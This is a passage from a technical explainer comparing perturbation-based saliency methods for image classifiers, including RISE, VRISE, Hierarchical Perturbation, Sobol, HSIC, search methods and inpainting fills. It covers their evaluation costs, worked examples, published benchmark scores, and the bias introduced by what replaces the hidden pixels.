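A larger test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, with 49 cells and the original paper's number of masks. Running both methods three times on two networks took 3.6 billion evaluations. On ResNet50, the scores by number of objects were as follows, again with squares first:

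| Objects in photo | Photos | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,285 | 0.096 / 0.089 | 0.667 / 0.674 | 88.7% / 87.4% |
| 2 to 4 | 9,337 | 0.104 / 0.096 | 0.638 / 0.646 | 84.6% / 83.5% |
| 5 or more | 2,378 | 0.132 / 0.121 | 0.600 / 0.610 | 75.9% / 73.9% |

In every group, polygons improved deletion and insertion but reduced pointing accuracy. Sakowicz concludes that polygons help most when an image contains several objects. For deletion on ResNet50, the improvement grew with the number of objects, from 6.9% to 8.3%. On VGG16, it rose from 8.3% for one object to 8.9% for two to four, then fell to 8.0% for five or more.

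There is reason to be cautious even about the overall improvement from polygons. Sakowicz's run of ordinary RISE scored 0.658 for insertion on ResNet50, while Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.727 with the same settings. He ruled out several explanations but did not find the cause. The difference is about nine times as large as the improvement.

The other reason is blur. The width of RISE's soft edges depends on cell size, but in VRISE it can be set freely. When Sakowicz tried 2,352 combinations of settings on two photos, weaker blur than RISE's gave better maps, and blur strength mattered more than the use of polygons. In the larger tests he chose the Gaussian blur most similar to RISE's, but it wasn't identical, so part of the improvement may come from the edges instead of the shapes. He suggests testing square cells with adjustable blur, which would show whether it does.

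The two-photo results are weak evidence. With 49 cells and matched blur, polygons made the deletion score 36% worse on the photo with many objects, but about 4% better on the photos with several objects in the 200-photo test.

VRISE also takes longer to generate its masks, and its maps are no more consistent between runs than RISE's. Changing the shape of the cells doesn't remove the trade-off between detail and the number of masks.

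### Starting with large pieces

Both RISE and VRISE use cells of similar size across the whole photo, so a fine grid spends as much effort on the sky as on the dog. Occlusion with a small window does the same. The alternative is to test large pieces first and use small ones only where they seem worthwhile. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2022), in *Believe the HiPe*, call their version Hierarchical Perturbation. It works as follows:

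1. Run the classifier on the intact image and note the score.
2. Divide the image into a few large pieces.
3. Hide each piece separately, run the classifier and add the drop in score to the map over that piece.
4. Set a threshold, typically halfway between the lowest and highest values in the map.
5. Divide the pieces that reach the threshold into smaller ones and ignore the rest.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the pieces reach the smallest size allowed.

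In a simplified example, the pieces don't overlap and start at 32 pixels wide. The first round takes 49 evaluations. If five pieces pass the threshold, the second round tests 20 pieces, each 16 pixels wide. If six of those pass, the third tests 24 pieces, each 8 pixels wide. The total is 93 evaluations, plus one for the intact image, whereas testing every 8-pixel piece would take 784.

The saving depends on how much of the photo matters. If every piece passed, the three rounds would take 1,029 evaluations, more than going straight to the smallest size. A threshold halfway up the range makes this unlikely unless all the drops are nearly equal.

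Cooper and colleagues report that Hierarchical Perturbation is more than 20 times faster than existing model-agnostic methods, with maps of similar or better quality. They measured time in seconds rather than counting model evaluations, so the figure also depends on the hardware and software. The speedup may be smaller for someone who can run thousands of masked copies at once, because each round has to wait for the previous one. Like occlusion, Hierarchical Perturbation gives the same map every time.

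The main risk is in step 5, because the method never returns to a piece it has ignored. A large piece might contain a dog's ear that adds 0.2 to the score for "dog" and part of a cat that takes 0.2 away. Hiding both leaves the score unchanged, so the method ignores the piece and never tests the ear on its own. The method can also miss a small detail if another part of the photo has a much larger effect. If the largest drop is 0.6 and the smallest is zero, a piece with a drop of 0.2 falls below the threshold of 0.3 and is ignored.

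Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also miss features that matter in combination. If either the dog's head or its body is enough for the classifier to recognize it, the method, like occlusion, misses the dog when the two are in different pieces. If one large piece covers both, the first round finds the dog, but later rounds can't show which part matters.

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, also work from coarse to fine, but they base the values on Shapley coefficients, which take combinations of pieces into account. Testing every combination of 784 cells is impossible, but four large pieces have only 16 combinations, so the method can compute its values without random sampling. In the dog example, the head and the body would each get 0.4, and the lawn would get zero. This would take 16 evaluations, compared with five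 for running the intact image and hiding each piece once.

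## Getting a map from fewer evaluations

Testing large pieces first takes fewer evaluations because later rounds skip most of the photo. Sobol attribution and HSIC attribution still use random masks over the whole photo, but they need fewer evaluations because they spread the masks more evenly and compute the map from the scores differently.

### Shares of the variance

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) borrows a technique that engineers use to find which inputs of a simulation matter most. The classifier's score varies from mask to mask, and a cell's Sobol index is the share of that variance that comes from that cell.

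Let $Z_i$ be the mask value of cell $i$ and $Z_{\sim i}$ the values of all the other cells. The first-order index $S_i$ and the total index $T_i$ are

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid Z_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid Z_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

$S_i$ measures how much the score, averaged over the other cells, varies as cell $i$ changes. $T_i$ measures how much the score varies when the other cells are fixed and only cell $i$ changes. The total index $T_i$ therefore includes effects that cell $i$ has only in combination with other cells.

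Take the dog classifier that needs only the head or the body. The lawn has no effect, so two regions are enough here, each visible half the time:

| | Body hidden | Body visible |
|---|---|---|
| Head hidden | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Head visible | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The mean score is 0.7 and the variance is 0.12. The average score is 0.9 with the head visible and 0.5 with it hidden. The variance of those two averages is 0.04, so the head's first-order index is $0.04/0.12 = 1/3$.

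For the head's total index, we compute the variance with the body visible and with it hidden, then average the two. When the body is visible, the score is 0.9 whether or not the head is masked, so the variance is zero. When the body is hidden, the score is 0.1 or 0.9, so the variance is 0.16. The average is 0.08, and the total index is $0.08/0.12 = 2/3$. The body gets the same values as the head. The lawn gets exactly zero, which RISE's raw formula never gives it.

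If the classifier needs both the head and the body, all these indices stay the same. So Sobol attribution, like RISE, can't tell the two classifiers apart.

With on/off masks and $p = 0.5$, the first-order index also equals $\psi_i^2 / (4\operatorname{Var}(f))$, where $\psi_i$ is the Banzhaf value. It therefore ranks the cells as RISE does, except that it ignores the sign of $\psi_i$. Only the total index, which Fel and colleagues use for their maps, can add new information to the ranking.

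### Changing one cell at a time

Fel and colleagues estimate the total index as follows:

1. Draw two sets of $n$ masks, $P$ and $Q$. The mask values can be anything from 0 to 1, so a cell may be dimmed instead of hidden.
2. Run the classifier on the copies masked with $P$ and $Q$.
3. For each cell $i$, take every mask in $P$, replace only the value of cell $i$ with the one from the matching mask in $Q$, and run the classifier again. Call these masks $P^{(i)}$.
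4. Average the squared changes in the score:

$$\hat{T}_i = \frac{1}{\hat V}\cdot\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(P_j) - f(P_j^{(i)})\big)^2.$$

Here $\hat V$ is the variance of the scores for $P$. The factor of 2 appears because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance.

This takes $n(d+2)$ evaluations for a grid of $d$ cells. Fel and colleagues use an 11 by 11 grid and $n = 32$, which gives $32 \times 123 = 3{,}936$ evaluations, about half of RISE's usual number for ResNet50.

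The masks come from a low-discrepancy sequence, a list of points that fills the space more evenly than random draws. Eight random numbers between 0 and 1 have about a 0.2% chance of falling one in each eighth of the range, while the first eight values of a Sobol sequence always do. Averages over evenly spread points usually converge with fewer points if the function is reasonably smooth. It is less clear how much this helps with 121 cells and only 32 masks, because 32 points, however well spaced, cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations.

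The estimator has one clear advantage over RISE's. It gives an irrelevant cell an index of exactly zero, even in a short run, because changing that cell never changes the score. However, a relevant cell can also get zero by chance. In the goldfish photo, with five interchangeable fish and random on/off masks at $p = 0.5$, a fish cell changes the score only if its own value flips and the other four fish are hidden. The probability of this is 1/32 per comparison. With $n = 32$ comparisons per cell, a given fish has a 36% chance of getting zero. On a 7 by 7 grid, 8,000 evaluations allow $n = 156$, which reduces that chance to below 1%.

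### What 492 evaluations buy

Fel and colleagues report "competitive scores" with 16 times fewer evaluations than RISE. These are their deletion scores for ResNet50V2, a revised version of ResNet50, on 2,000 ImageNet photos:

| Evaluations | Masks in each set, $n$ | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 492 | 4 | 0.151 |
| 984 | 8 | 0.140 |
| 1,968 | 16 | 0.123 |
| 2,952 | 24 | 0.120 |
| 3,936 | 32 | 0.121 |

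Calling 0.151 "competitive" is generous, because RISE scored 0.127 with 8,000 evaluations and five of the seven white-box methods in the comparison also did better than 0.151. At 492 evaluations, each cell's value is based on only four comparisons. The result at 1,968 evaluations is more impressive, since it slightly beats RISE with about a quarter of the evaluations. Further evaluations improve the score very little.

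On the insertion test, however, RISE did better than Sobol attribution, scoring 0.546 to 0.370 on the same network and also winning on the three others. Fel and colleagues give insertion less weight because it starts from a blank image, far from the photo being explained, and because the first few pixels added have a large influence. Those are fair reasons to prefer deletion, but a gap this large still means that Sobol attribution's top-ranked regions are much worse than RISE's at restoring the score on their own.

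Some of the difference may come from the grid. Sobol attribution used 121 cells and RISE used 49, and smaller cells tend to improve deletion scores and worsen insertion scores. In the HSIC paper's tests on the network MobileNetV2, going from 6 to 10 cells per side improved HSIC's deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but lowered its insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

Fel and colleagues also tried maps made from first-order indices, which scored 0.170 for deletion on ResNet50V2, against 0.121 for the total index. They conclude that interactions between regions matter, which is probably true, but this result is weak evidence for it. The first-order estimator compares masks that have only one cell in common, so with $n = 32$ independent masks its typical error is roughly 0.2. The 121 first-order indices add up to at most 1, so their average is less than 0.01, far smaller than that error, and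 these maps may have been mostly noise.

### Variance has no sign

A total index measures how much a cell moves the score but not in which direction. If a cat in the image lowers the softmax probability of "dog", it adds to the variance, so it can appear as bright as the dog in the map for "dog".

To fix this, Fel and colleagues propose a signed variant, which hides each cell once in the otherwise intact photo and multiplies the total index by the sign of the drop:

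$$\hat{T}_i \times \operatorname{sign}\big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the photo with cell $i$ hidden. For 121 cells, this adds 122 evaluations, including the one for the intact photo.

The signed variant did better in three of four pointing-game comparisons. The largest gain was on VOC with VGG16, where accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.8%, but on VOC with ResNet50 it fell from 89.6% to 86.7%. Deletion scores got worse on all four networks, for example from 0.121 to 0.145 on ResNet50V2. Fel and colleagues recommend the signed variant for photos with several kinds of object and the unsigned one for photos with a single object.

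The sign comes from occlusion, so when either the head or the body of the dog is enough for the classifier, the signed map is as blank as occlusion's. With a real classifier, hiding either part would more likely raise or lower the score slightly, and the direction of that change would put an important region at the top or the bottom of the ranking. The evaluations in step 3 already show whether the score tends to rise when the cell gets brighter in photos where much of the rest is hidden. This is better information for choosing the sign, and using it would require no extra evaluations.

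### HSIC: does hiding a cell change the scores?

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. Here the quantities are a cell's mask value and the classifier's score. If the masked copies that show the cell have the same distribution of scores as those that hide it, the cell is irrelevant and its HSIC is zero. The more the two distributions differ, the higher the HSIC.

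HSIC compares distributions using pairs of masked copies. The function $k$ is 1 if both copies treat the cell the same way and 0 if they don't. The function $l$ measures how similar their scores are, falling from 1 for equal scores towards 0 as the scores move apart. It follows a bell curve whose width is set from the median score. If a cell matters, copies that treat it the same way should have more similar scores.

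For the dog classifier that needs only the head or the body, suppose the similarity $l$ between the scores 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.6. Two copies that both show the head always score 0.9, so their similarity is 1. If both hide it, their scores match half the time, and the average similarity is 0.8. The average over these two cases is 0.9. If one copy shows the head and the other hides it, the average is 0.8. At $p = 0.5$, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.025. For the lawn, the two averages are equal, so HSIC is zero.

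With $N$ masks, the estimate for one cell is

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(K J L J),$$

where $K$ and $L$ are $N$ by $N$ tables of $k$ and $l$ for every pair of copies, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $J$ is the identity matrix with $1/N$ subtracted from every entry. Multiplying by $J$ subtracts the averages.

Each evaluation contributes to the value of every cell, as in RISE. In Sobol attribution, most evaluations contribute to only one. Novello and colleagues use 764 or 1,536 evaluations with a 7 by 7 grid, and report these averages over 1,000 ImageNet photos:

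| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | EfficientNet deletion | EfficientNet insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.113 | 0.439 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.104 | 0.309 |
| HSIC, 764 evaluations | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.095 | 0.357 |
| HSIC, 1,536 evaluations | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.094 | 0.366 |

EfficientNet is a network designed to need little computation. HSIC has the best deletion scores here with about a tenth of RISE's usual 8,000 evaluations, and doubling the number of masks hardly improves them. RISE still scores better on insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that RISE's maps are more spread out, so the early steps of the insertion test also restore useful secondary details. The scores for Sobol attribution all match those in the earlier paper to three decimals, although that paper used 2,000 photos, so they were probably copied rather than measured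 again. This makes the comparison with Sobol attribution less direct than it looks.

### Where the saving may come from

HSIC sounds very different from RISE, but the two are closely related. If we replace the bell curve in $l$ with the plain product of the two scores, the estimate for a cell becomes proportional to

$$\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(f_j - \bar f\,\big)\, Z_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $f_j$ is the score of masked copy $j$ and $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if that copy shows the cell. Inside the brackets is the RISE sum with the mean score subtracted from each score, the correction that removed most of the noise from the goldfish map. When a classifier has only two possible scores, as in the dog and goldfish examples, the bell curve gives the same ranking too. HSIC can then differ from corrected RISE only in losing the sign.

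For real classifiers, HSIC can also detect a cell that changes the spread of the scores but not their mean. However, much of its advantage over RISE may come from subtracting the mean. In the goldfish example, subtracting the mean had the same effect as using 41 times as many masks, and HSIC's saving is about tenfold. Both papers compare their methods with the original RISE formula, so neither shows how much of the saving would remain if RISE also subtracted the mean.

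HSIC's method of drawing masks probably helps too. Novello and colleagues use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal slices for each cell and takes one value from each slice. Rounding those values to 0 or 1 would leave every cell visible in exactly half of the copies. In RISE, some cells are visible in more copies than others, which is a major source of noise, and this sampling removes that unevenness before the classifier runs.

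### What "converges faster" means

Both papers measure speed by comparing maps from shorter runs of each method with a reference map from a long run of the same method. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the cells in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Fel and colleagues tested Sobol attribution and RISE on 500 ImageNet photos, using EfficientNet and a 7 by 7 grid. They measured how closely the maps correlated with a reference map made from 10,000 evaluations. After 1,000 evaluations, the correlation was 0.8 for Sobol attribution and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000, it was 0.97 for Sobol attribution and 0.73 for RISE. Novello and colleagues used 100 photos, the same network and grid size, and a reference map made from 13,000 evaluations. In their curves, HSIC converges much faster than both RISE and Sobol attribution.

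Each method has its own reference map, so a high correlation means only that further evaluations would change the map very little. A program that ignored the classifier and always highlighted the centre of the photo would have a correlation of 1 from the start. Occlusion would also have a correlation of 1, since it gives the same map every time.

The correlations may also exaggerate the gap. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list, so a short run normally uses the same masks as the start of a long one. Fel and colleagues don't mention randomising the sequence between runs. If they didn't, most of the evaluations used for the 7,000-evaluation map were also used for its reference, and the two maps would partly agree however noisy they were.

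Rank correlation also gives background cells as much weight as object cells. Suppose nine of 49 cells matter and two RISE maps rank those nine identically, but the order of the other 40 is random. The correlation is only 0.46, even though the maps would look the same to someone looking for the object. Sobol attribution has less of this problem because the noise in a cell's score shrinks with the cell's effect.

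The reference maps themselves can disagree. Take a photo of a pair of glasses and a classifier that gives "monocle" a score of 0.9 when exactly one lens is visible and 0.1 otherwise. These are the values that each method would reach for one lens with unlimited on/off masks at $p = 0.5$, next to those for the dog's head:

| Score is 0.9 when | RISE, mean subtracted | Sobol total index | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
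| Head or body is visible | 0.2 | 2/3 | 0.025 |
| Head and body are both visible | 0.2 | 2/3 | 0.025 |
| Exactly one lens is visible | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the glasses, RISE and HSIC would converge on a blank map, and Sobol attribution would converge on a map with both lenses at the maximum. Novello and colleagues give a similar example of inputs that matter only together, and show that HSIC can recover them by measuring pairs of cells and subtracting the value of each cell alone, with no further evaluations. In a photo of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single cell, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They picked their examples by hand and note that many photos have no strong interactions. The pair values have no sign either, so they can't show whether two regions are substitutes or are both needed.

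What a method measures can matter more than its speed, as Fel and colleagues found when they applied Sobol attribution to film reviews. With the language model BERT, hiding one word at a time gave a better deletion score (0.531) than the signed variant of Sobol (0.598). The signed variant improved to 0.527 when they changed the masks to hide about 5% of the words instead of half.

The deletion scores are therefore better evidence for these methods than the convergence curves, but they don't measure whether the maps help people. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that attribution methods were enough to reveal biases in simple cases but were of little use to real users in complex ones.

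### Picking regions one after another

Search methods don't average over masks at all. They build up a set of visible regions step by step, and each choice depends on the regions already chosen. The basic version, greedy search, works like this:

1. Divide the photo into regions, for example 64 superpixels.
2. Try each region on its own and keep the best.
3. Try adding each remaining region to the ones already kept, and keep the best again.
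4. Repeat until every region has a place in the order.

This means testing $64 + 63 + \dots + 1 = 2{,}080$ sets of regions. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* reports about 4,100 evaluations per photo for greedy search, close to twice that number. This would make sense if the search evaluates each set twice, once with only those regions visible and once with only those regions hidden.

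The second evaluation helps when either of two regions is enough for a high score. If the dog's head or body is enough, the search picks the head first, and adding the body doesn't raise the score. Judged only by the score with the chosen regions visible, the body looks as unimportant as the lawn. But hiding the head and the body together makes the score drop sharply, while hiding the head and a piece of lawn doesn't, so the body correctly comes second.

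*PhaseWin* (2026) needs fewer evaluations because it compares only a limited group of promising regions at each stage instead of rescoring all of them. The number of evaluations grows almost in proportion to the number of regions, not to its square. In tests in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, it used about 1,500 to 1,900 evaluations per photo with two image classifiers, and up to about 2,200 with models that answer questions about images. On correctly classified photos, its insertion score was close to that of greedy search with ResNet-101 (0.804 against 0.841), but well below it with a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions (0.569 against 0.668).

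Many users only want to know which few regions matter most, so the same paper proposes TRACE, which looks for a good set of a fixed size, such as eight regions out of 64. It tries 32 random sets, keeps the best seven, makes the regions in them more likely to appear in the next round, and stops after five rounds. This takes at most 160 evaluations. There are about 4.4 billion possible sets, so TRACE isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

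| Method | Regions | Evaluations per photo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, ResNet50 setting | 49 cells | 8,000 | Map |
| Sobol | 121 cells | 3,936 | Map without signs |
| HSIC | 49 cells | 764 or 1,536 | Map without signs |
| Greedy search | 64 superpixels | about 4,100 | Order of regions |
| PhaseWin | 64 superpixels | about 1,500 to 2,200 | Order of regions |
| TRACE | 64 superpixels | up to 160 | One set of regions |

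The counts come from different papers and networks, so they show how many evaluations each method typically uses, not how many each needs for an equally good explanation. Unlike RISE, a search also has to start again for each class, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* reports much higher insertion scores for search than for other methods, including RISE and HSIC. It also notes that the search directly optimises what the insertion test measures. The high scores are therefore partly a result of what the search optimises. The search may also settle on an odd collection of fragments that scores highly on a plain background, even if the classifier relies on something else in the intact photo.

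The same concern applies to the paper's most striking result. For two models that answer questions about images, a single mask chosen by TRACE corrected a wrong answer in 255 of 270 cases and 288 of 300 cases. But TRACE had chosen each mask based on the probability the model gave to the right answer when that mask was applied. The result shows that the model can often answer correctly when certain parts of the photo are hidden, but it doesn't show what misled the model in the full photo.

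## What to put in place of the hidden pixels

All the methods so far put something in place of the pixels they hide, and the classifier responds to the replacement as well as to the missing pixels. A photo with a grey square in it is unlike almost anything in the usual training data. If the score falls when the square covers a dog's face, the cause may be the missing face or the square itself.

Covering a region that shouldn't matter gives a rough idea of the square's own effect. Suppose the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when the square covers the face, and from 0.9 to 0.75 when it covers empty lawn. Perhaps 0.15 of the first drop then comes from the square itself. If the square lowered the score by 0.15 everywhere, the order of the regions would stay the same and the map would still be useful. But the effect depends on what the square covers. Fully hiding a pixel changes its value by $b -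 x$, so a black square barely changes a black sheep but greatly changes a white one. A map made with a black fill could therefore show the black sheep as unimportant just because its colour matches the fill.

### Zero is not black

Petsiuk and colleagues write RISE as the image multiplied by a mask, which looks like a black fill. In practice their hidden pixels are grey. Software usually normalises an image before it reaches the network, by subtracting the mean colour $\mu$ of the training images and often dividing by a standard deviation $s$:

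$$g(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{s}.$$

*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* points out that RISE multiplies the normalised image by the mask. A line of algebra then gives

$$m \odot g(x) = g\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \mu\big).$$

The right-hand side is the usual masking formula with the mean colour as the fill. After normalisation, zero stands for "average", not "dark".

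If a pixel has brightness 200, the mean is 120, and we ignore the division by $s$, the normalised value is 80. A mask value of 0 changes this to 0, which corresponds to a brightness of 120, and a mask value of 0.5 changes it to 40, which corresponds to 160. Multiplying by the mask before normalisation would instead give brightnesses of 0 and 100. The mean colour for ImageNet is a dull grey, roughly (124, 117, 104) in RGB.

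The order of masking and normalising matters when explaining a private model. An API usually takes an ordinary photo and normalises it later, so multiplying the photo by a mask turns the hidden pixels black. To match the original RISE, the user has to fill them with the mean colour instead.

The mean colour isn't perfectly neutral either. Brunke and colleagues note that an input of zeros still produces activity in ResNet-50, because its layers add constants.

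### Five fills, different maps

Brunke and colleagues made RISE maps with five fills: black, mid-grey, white, the mean colour (zero after preprocessing) and a heavily blurred copy of the photo. They used 16,384 masks per map and kept only photos whose maps agreed between runs, so random variation in the masks is unlikely to explain the differences they found between fills.

In a photo of several people, the map highlighted more of them with one fill than with another. In a photo of a bird, it highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another. Brunke and colleagues conclude that RISE depends heavily on the fill. However, they show only four photos, chosen because the maps differ, and don't report how often this happens.

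The fill also affects the tests that compare maps. Brunke and colleagues used a version of the deletion test that measures the area above the curve, so a higher score is better. When they tested the same two maps of a flamingo photo with different fills, RISE scored higher than Grad-CAM with a blurred copy of the photo but lower with the mean colour.

RISE's own result for the flamingo was also better with the blurred fill, although its map came from masks filled with the mean colour. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that RISE benefits when the test uses the same fill as its masks, because it comes from one photo and the better method can vary between photos even with the same fill. With the mean colour, Grad-CAM did better on a chimpanzee and RISE did better on a beacon.

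In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods with ResNet50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photos. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed considerably with the fill. The fills included constant colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels.

They also prove that this can happen with a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + c$. When the fill is zero, occlusion and RISE both rank the pixels by $w_i x_i$ and get the best possible deletion score. If the test adds random noise to each pixel instead, the change in $f(x)$ depends on $w_i$ but not on $x_i$. The best map is then a plain gradient map, which is also correct but measures a different property of the classifier.

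Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the network's normal inputs. A method can therefore score well by quickly restoring something that looks like a photo, even if it hasn't found the evidence that matters in the intact image.

A ranking can also change because the methods are too close to separate. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) ranked the methods differently on the same 120 images after switching from a blurred fill to the mean colour, but the uncertainty was too large for either fill to separate them reliably.

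Picard and colleagues suggest that a fill should remove the information in the hidden region and keep the image close to what the network normally receives. They measured the first by how far the network's raw outputs fell, and the second by the distance to the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal features. None of the existing fills they tested did well on both. They propose filling the region with an artificial image optimised to leave the network's second-to-last layer inactive. This improves the trade-off, but making the image requires access to the network's internals.

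### Crosswords, mazes and missing patches

Missingness bias is the error that a fill introduces into a classifier's output. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared this bias in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They removed squares 16 pixels wide from 10,000 ImageNet photos. For ResNet-50, they painted the squares black, but for ViT-S they could leave them out:

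1. Divide the 224-by-224-pixel photo into 196 squares.
2. Turn each square into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position.
3. Delete the tokens for the hidden squares.
4. Pass the remaining tokens to the network's attention layers, which accept any number of them.

Nothing replaces the missing squares, and the remaining squares keep their original positions. A convolutional network can't leave squares out like this because its filters slide across a complete grid.

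With half of the squares black, many of ResNet-50's predictions changed to a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which is understandable because scattered black squares look like a crossword. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the photo was black, the new labels had little to do with the original ones. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

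The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the regions it ranked most important for each pair of colours. These regions agreed barely more than those from random explanations. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly when tokens were deleted, but only because deletion uses no fill colour.

Their removal test is better evidence. They removed the regions that LIME ranked highest for a network and checked how quickly the prediction changed. They repeated this with a random ranking and with rankings from two other networks. On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On ViT-S, the network's own ranking changed the predictions fastest.

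Deleting tokens only partly explains why the transformer did better. When Jain and colleagues painted the squares black for ViT-S too, it still had much less bias than ResNet-50, and deleting the tokens reduced the bias further.

These results don't transfer directly to occlusion or RISE, which the study didn't test. The bias was smaller with very large squares, so a single 64-pixel occlusion square probably causes less bias than dozens of small black ones. RISE is more worrying because it hides about half of the photo, although its pieces are larger and have soft edges.

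Filling the hidden pixels with the mean colour or random colours didn't solve the problem, because the results were close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise photos that were blurred all over, so a blurred fill leaves some of the evidence in place.

RISE would need some changes to work by deleting tokens. A token is either present or absent, so the masks would need hard edges that line up with the transformer's squares. The user would also need control over the network's internal steps, which an API normally doesn't provide.

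### Correcting the network instead

Another approach is to train the network on masked images, so that they are no longer unlike its training data. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares removed. The LIME ranking computed from the retrained network then did better than the alternatives in the removal test. However, this ranking explains the retrained network rather than the original one.

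*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) instead changes how an existing convolutional network processes a masked image. At each layer, the method extends the visible part slightly into the hidden part by averaging neighbouring values. This gives the filters smooth values at the border and keeps the rest of the hidden area out of the calculation. With this method, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of over 70% when up to half of the squares were removed at random. The network did better with grey squares than with black ones, and better still with this method.

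The shape of the mask can also reveal what it hides. A hole cut exactly around a dog has the dog's outline. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, removing random squares reduced accuracy more than removing the most salient squares first, apparently because scattered squares look more like a maze. Occlusion's plain square and RISE's random grid don't follow an object's outline, which is an advantage over superpixels.

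Transformers also have this problem when the hidden squares are painted over instead of deleted. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) tested a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, on medical images with black patches. On brain scans, its predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible.

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network alone and corrects its raw outputs $z$ with a linear formula:

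$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

Here $b$ is a list of constants, not a fill. MCal fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the intact one. The brain-scan classifier has four classes, so it needs only 20 fitted numbers. MCal greatly reduced the bias and often did better than retraining, while replacing black with the mean colour gave inconsistent results. MCal doesn't need the network's weights, as long as the API returns the raw outputs for every class.

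MCal has a weakness as a tool for explanation, however, because it learns to restore the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour and the prediction should change. It may therefore remove some of the real effect of hiding evidence along with the bias. Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class across many images, which can't show whether the correction was right for a particular scan.

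### Painting in a plausible background

Ideally, we would fill a hidden region with each thing that could plausibly be there in turn and average the classifier's scores. Sarpong and Commey describe a method that does this, prediction difference analysis, and note that it needs a model of what the hidden pixels could be, given the rest of the image. A practical substitute is inpainting, in which a generative model fills in one plausible version of the region.

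In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) add inpainting to LIME. Their method, LILI, changes only how LIME hides superpixels. It expands each superpixel by a few pixels in every direction, then fills the expanded areas with an inpainting model called LaMa. A map typically takes 1,000 masked copies.

The mask must be expanded because superpixels rarely follow an object's edge exactly. In a photo of rose hips, the unexpanded mask left a thin rim of the fruit visible, and LaMa used the rim to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so the fruit would have seemed unimportant. With an expanded mask, LaMa painted background instead, and the confidence dropped sharply.

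Expanding too far causes the opposite problem, because each superpixel then also hides part of its neighbours and is credited with their effect. Of the four expansions that Lindl and colleagues tried (0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels), 3 pixels gave the best average saliency score. A map scores well if a small crop around its highlighted regions is enough for the classifier to recognise the object.

The table compares ordinary LIME with LILI and with LIME-G, an earlier version that uses an older inpainting model, DeepFill. The inpainting methods' saliency scores and times are for a 3-pixel expansion, and the agreement figures are for 5 pixels.

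| Method | Fill | Distance from real photos (lower is better) | Saliency score (lower is better) | Agreement between runs | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Mean colour of the superpixel | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 s |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.699 | 0.723 | 8.9 s |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 | −1.816 | 0.852 | 12.3 s |

Masked images filled in with LaMa were much closer to real photos than those filled with flat colours, but those filled in with DeepFill were further from real photos than the flat-colour ones. Inpainting therefore doesn't always make masked images more realistic.

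The improvement in the explanations is less certain. The gap of 0.19 between LIME and LILI is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same confidence. But the test used only 100 photos, and the scores varied far more between photos than between methods. LILI's maps were also slightly less stable, perhaps because what LaMa paints in one region depends on which other regions are hidden.

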